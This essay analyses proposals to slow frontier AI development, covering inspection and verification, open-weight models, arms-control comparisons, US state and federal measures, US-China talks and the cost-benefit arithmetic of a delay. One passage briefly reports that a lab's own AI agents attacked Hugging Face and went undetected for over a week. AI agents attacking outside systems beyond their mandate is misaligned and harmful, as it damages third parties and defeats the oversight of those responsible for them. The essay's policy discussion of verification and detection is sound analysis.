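Amodei calls giving evaluators employee-like access the key step in verifying any promise about pace, and compares these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. They would be well placed to see which model was doing which research. But a company that planned to cheat would have good reason to keep them out, so the law would have to require their access.

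Supporters of a slowdown also differ over who should set the limits. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but doubts that the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing down. The lead sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois safety laws were more willing to let the companies begin. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), they asked the labs to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" at once, which third parties could verify. This partly answers Karpf's objection because outsiders would check compliance, although the companies would still write the terms.

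The summer's incidents suggest that violations of a slowdown would be hard to detect. OpenAI took more than a week to learn that its own agents were attacking Hugging Face, and Anthropic took about three months to find its first break-in. Inspectors who relied on the companies' records would have missed at least as much. A large secret training run should be easier to find, because it needs a lot of chips, electricity and staff, any of whom could talk. Protecting whistleblowers may therefore help enforce a pact as much as any technical tool.

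Experts disagree about whether the tools for a slowdown exist. According to the July letter, the world lacks them. Felix Choussat and Adam Khoja argue, in an article summarised by the Center for AI Safety, that current technology could support a slowdown and that the barrier is political will. Their argument is more plausible for a limit inside one country, where a government can demand records and send inspectors. Between countries, political will depends partly on verification, because a government that doubts it can catch the other side cheating is unlikely to sign.

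### Open-weight models close behind

If the leading American companies all stopped, and everyone could confirm it, developers of open-weight models would still be free to continue. According to the Center for AI Safety, the UK's AI Security Institute found that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities, down from six to ten months in 2025.

If the leading developers stopped and open-weight developers kept their current pace, the open-weight developers would catch up in four to seven months. If the leaders slowed to half speed instead, the gap would close in eight to 14 months. Catching up would probably take a little longer than these estimates, because followers learn from the models ahead of them and would have less to copy. Even so, a year-long halt would need to cover open-weight developers too, or the most capable model in the world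 might be one that anybody could download and strip of its safeguards.

Slowing only the leading developers would also shorten the time companies have to repair their software. With a smaller lead, fewer months would pass between a closed model's first discovery of a new kind of attack and an open model's ability to repeat it.

Supporters of a slowdown can answer that open-weight developers also need chips, so a limit on computing power would apply to them as well. That is true of developers in countries that sign an agreement, but the limit can't recall a model that is already out, and the capabilities of that model would remain available whatever countries agreed later. According to the Center for AI Safety, WIRED reported in August that the White House planned to extend its model reviews to open-weight models once they reached the frontier. Those reviews would come too late for any model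 released before then.

### Where the comparison with arms control holds

Advocates of pacing often point to nuclear weapons. The comparison is good in one respect, since two rivals that distrusted each other still agreed to limits because both feared the alternative. Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, under which the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed a whole class of missiles and let inspectors watch. AI also resembles nuclear weapons because only a few organisations can afford to work at the frontier.

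Anthropic acknowledges that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, that their inputs have many ordinary uses, and that arms control treaties took decades to build. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* concludes that the history of arms control is an inadequate model for AI, and puts the shortage of time first among the obstacles.

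Hahn's deeper objection is that arms control succeeded by managing the deployment of weapons, never by pausing research in physics. He is mostly right, but the treaties against nuclear tests did restrict development as well as deployment. They were workable partly because seismometers in other countries can record an underground explosion. A training run produces no such signal. Inspectors can also confirm that a missile is gone by watching it being cut up, but a company that deletes a model may have kept a copy.

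Hahn also calls compliance "strategically irrational" for both the United States and China. That is true if they are in a prisoner's dilemma, but false if each would rather slow down together than race ahead alone. He thinks governments are far less willing to pay for meaningful verification of AI than they were for nuclear weapons, which suggests they aren't trying to find out which situation they are in.

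Even good verification doesn't enforce an agreement. The United States accused Russia of building a missile that broke the 1987 treaty, but detecting the violation didn't make Russia comply, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

### What governments have done so far

On September 29, 2026, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. It calls for internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary, though Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reported that it was "morally binding" and left room for legislation. In December, Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported the first deadlines. The companies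 have until December 31 to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

None of this limits how fast they build. Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centres at the same time, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

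The state laws are legally binding but have similar requirements. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes requirements in New York and California to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The laws' sponsors don't think this is enough. They wrote that coordinated pacing is probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, and that they were turning to the labs because AI was likely to move faster than governments.

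International efforts are weaker still. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not (The Next Web, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*). Without the two leading countries, even a strict agreement would have bound few of the developers that matter. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree on a global framework with independent oversight within a year (Al Jazeera, 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*).

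| Measure | Legal force | Does it slow anything? |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary | No; controls, audits and board oversight |
| Federal review of new models' cyber capabilities | Officially voluntary | Possibly a release, by up to 30 days |
| California's SB 53 | Law since January 2026 | No; disclosure, incident reports and whistleblower protection |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law, in effect from January 2027 | No; disclosure and incident reports |
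| Illinois's SB 315 | Law, in effect from the start of 2027 | No; audits from 2028 |
| Paris Call | Voluntary | No; testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about incidents |
| Guterres's appeal | A request | Not unless countries act on it |

The longest delays a government has imposed came from improvised orders. Nolan reported that Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks in summer 2026 to comply with export controls. The US government can evidently stop a company quickly, but an order to one company does not reassure its rivals.

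The disclosure laws could still help a later slowdown. Auditors who know a company well and a habit of reporting incidents are much of what a verification system would need. They would matter most in an assurance game, where better information can be enough to change what companies do.

### Washington and Beijing

China's foreign ministry responded to Amodei's September essay by describing the calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", Collins reports. Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that confrontation and malicious competition would disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody's interests. Amodei had also warned in the essay that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world, which gave the ministry another reason to object.

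Chinese scholars had been suspicious earlier. In June, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares at a valuation of nearly a trillion dollars days before its report on a possible pause. The paper described the report as a call for the world's labs to slow down or stop, though Anthropic had asked only for the option to do so.

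On September 26, China's State Council confirmed that China and the United States would hold an AI dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, in a statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House text is nearly identical but refers to "Super Intelligence" throughout. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue would meet by November. At a summit in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi Jinping urged the two countries to coordinate on AI safety and keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump did accept that the risks needed careful management (IANS, *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*, 2026).

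The clearest result concerned weapons. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that both leaders wanted humans involved in every military decision that uses AI. This rule would require human approval but wouldn't slow development. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how the rule would work.

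An incident channel is a modest start, but the history of nuclear arms control gives some reason for patience. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 and signed their first treaty limiting strategic weapons nine years later. However, few people who want AI to slow down think there is that much time.

Chips are the biggest obstacle to going further. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that the dispute over export controls remained unresolved. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), the United States had tightened its restrictions just before the meeting. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety and keep the export controls, which would let America slow down without losing its lead. To Beijing, a pact on those terms looks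 like an offer to stay behind. The obvious trade would give China more chips in return for inspections of its data centres, but Anthropic thinks more chips would let China catch up.

### When a delay would be worth it

Even an enforceable slowdown might cost more than it is worth. The basic rule is that a delay pays if

cut in the probability of disaster × cost of the disaster > benefits forgone.

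Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disaster would cost 1,000 units and that each year of delay forgoes 10 units of benefits, such as cures that arrive later. A one-year delay then breaks even if it cuts the probability of disaster by one percentage point. Three people who accept both of those numbers can still disagree completely:

| Invented view | Risk without delay | Risk with a one-year delay | Expected harm avoided | Benefits forgone |
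|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 10% | 7% | 30 units | 10 units |
| In between | 5% | 4% | 10 units | 10 units |
| Unworried | 1% | 0.9% | 1 unit | 10 units |

Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, so he must think the benefits of speed are substantial. Matthew Barnett of Mechanize, who argues against delay, would hardly deny that extinction would be terrible. They disagree because Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, while Barnett thinks delay would barely change it.

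Someone who counts all the people who might live in future centuries will put the loss from extinction far above 1,000 units, so even a tiny cut in risk would be enough to justify a slowdown. Barnett rejects that way of counting.

The first term depends on how much researchers would learn during a delay, as well as on how dangerous AI is. A person who puts the chance of disaster at 50% but expects researchers to learn nothing during a delay should see no benefit in waiting. Amodei's case for pacing therefore depends on how much researchers can learn from today's models.

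Whether a slowdown is worthwhile also depends on enforcement. Anthropic warns that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it lets the least cautious developers catch up. Suppose the worried person's delay cuts the risk by three points if everyone complies, but raises it by two if a careless rival takes the lead. If the delay forgoes 10 units of benefits in either case, it breaks even at a 60% chance that everyone complies. At 40%, it would not reduce the expected risk at all. Someone can therefore be very afraid of AI and still oppose a slowdown that they expect others to break.

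The size of the disaster matters just as much. Amodei's warning of a botnet that does hundreds of billions of dollars in damage is a poor argument for a general delay. If such an attack cost 500 billion dollars and a year's delay gave up 200 billion in benefits, the delay would have to cut the chance of the attack by at least 40 percentage points to be worthwhile. Better sandboxes and monitoring would cost far less. A general delay makes sense mainly as protection against disasters that kill enormous numbers of people or can't be undone.

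Opponents also point to how much money investors could lose. Axios reported that roughly 40% of the stock market was tied to AI and that a third of American wealth was in those shares. A slowdown would delay profits more than destroy them. If investors discount future profits by 8% a year, delaying all of them by one year would lower their value by about 7%. The actual fall could be much larger, since companies have borrowed to build data centres and frightened investors may drive prices down further. But that risk is a reason to announce limits early and phase them in.

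Narrow limits are easier to justify than broad ones. A short wait before new models help with AI research might forgo only half a unit of benefits, because customers could keep using existing agents. The wait would then be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by more than 0.05 percentage points, which is half the reduction that even the unworried person expects from a full year's delay.
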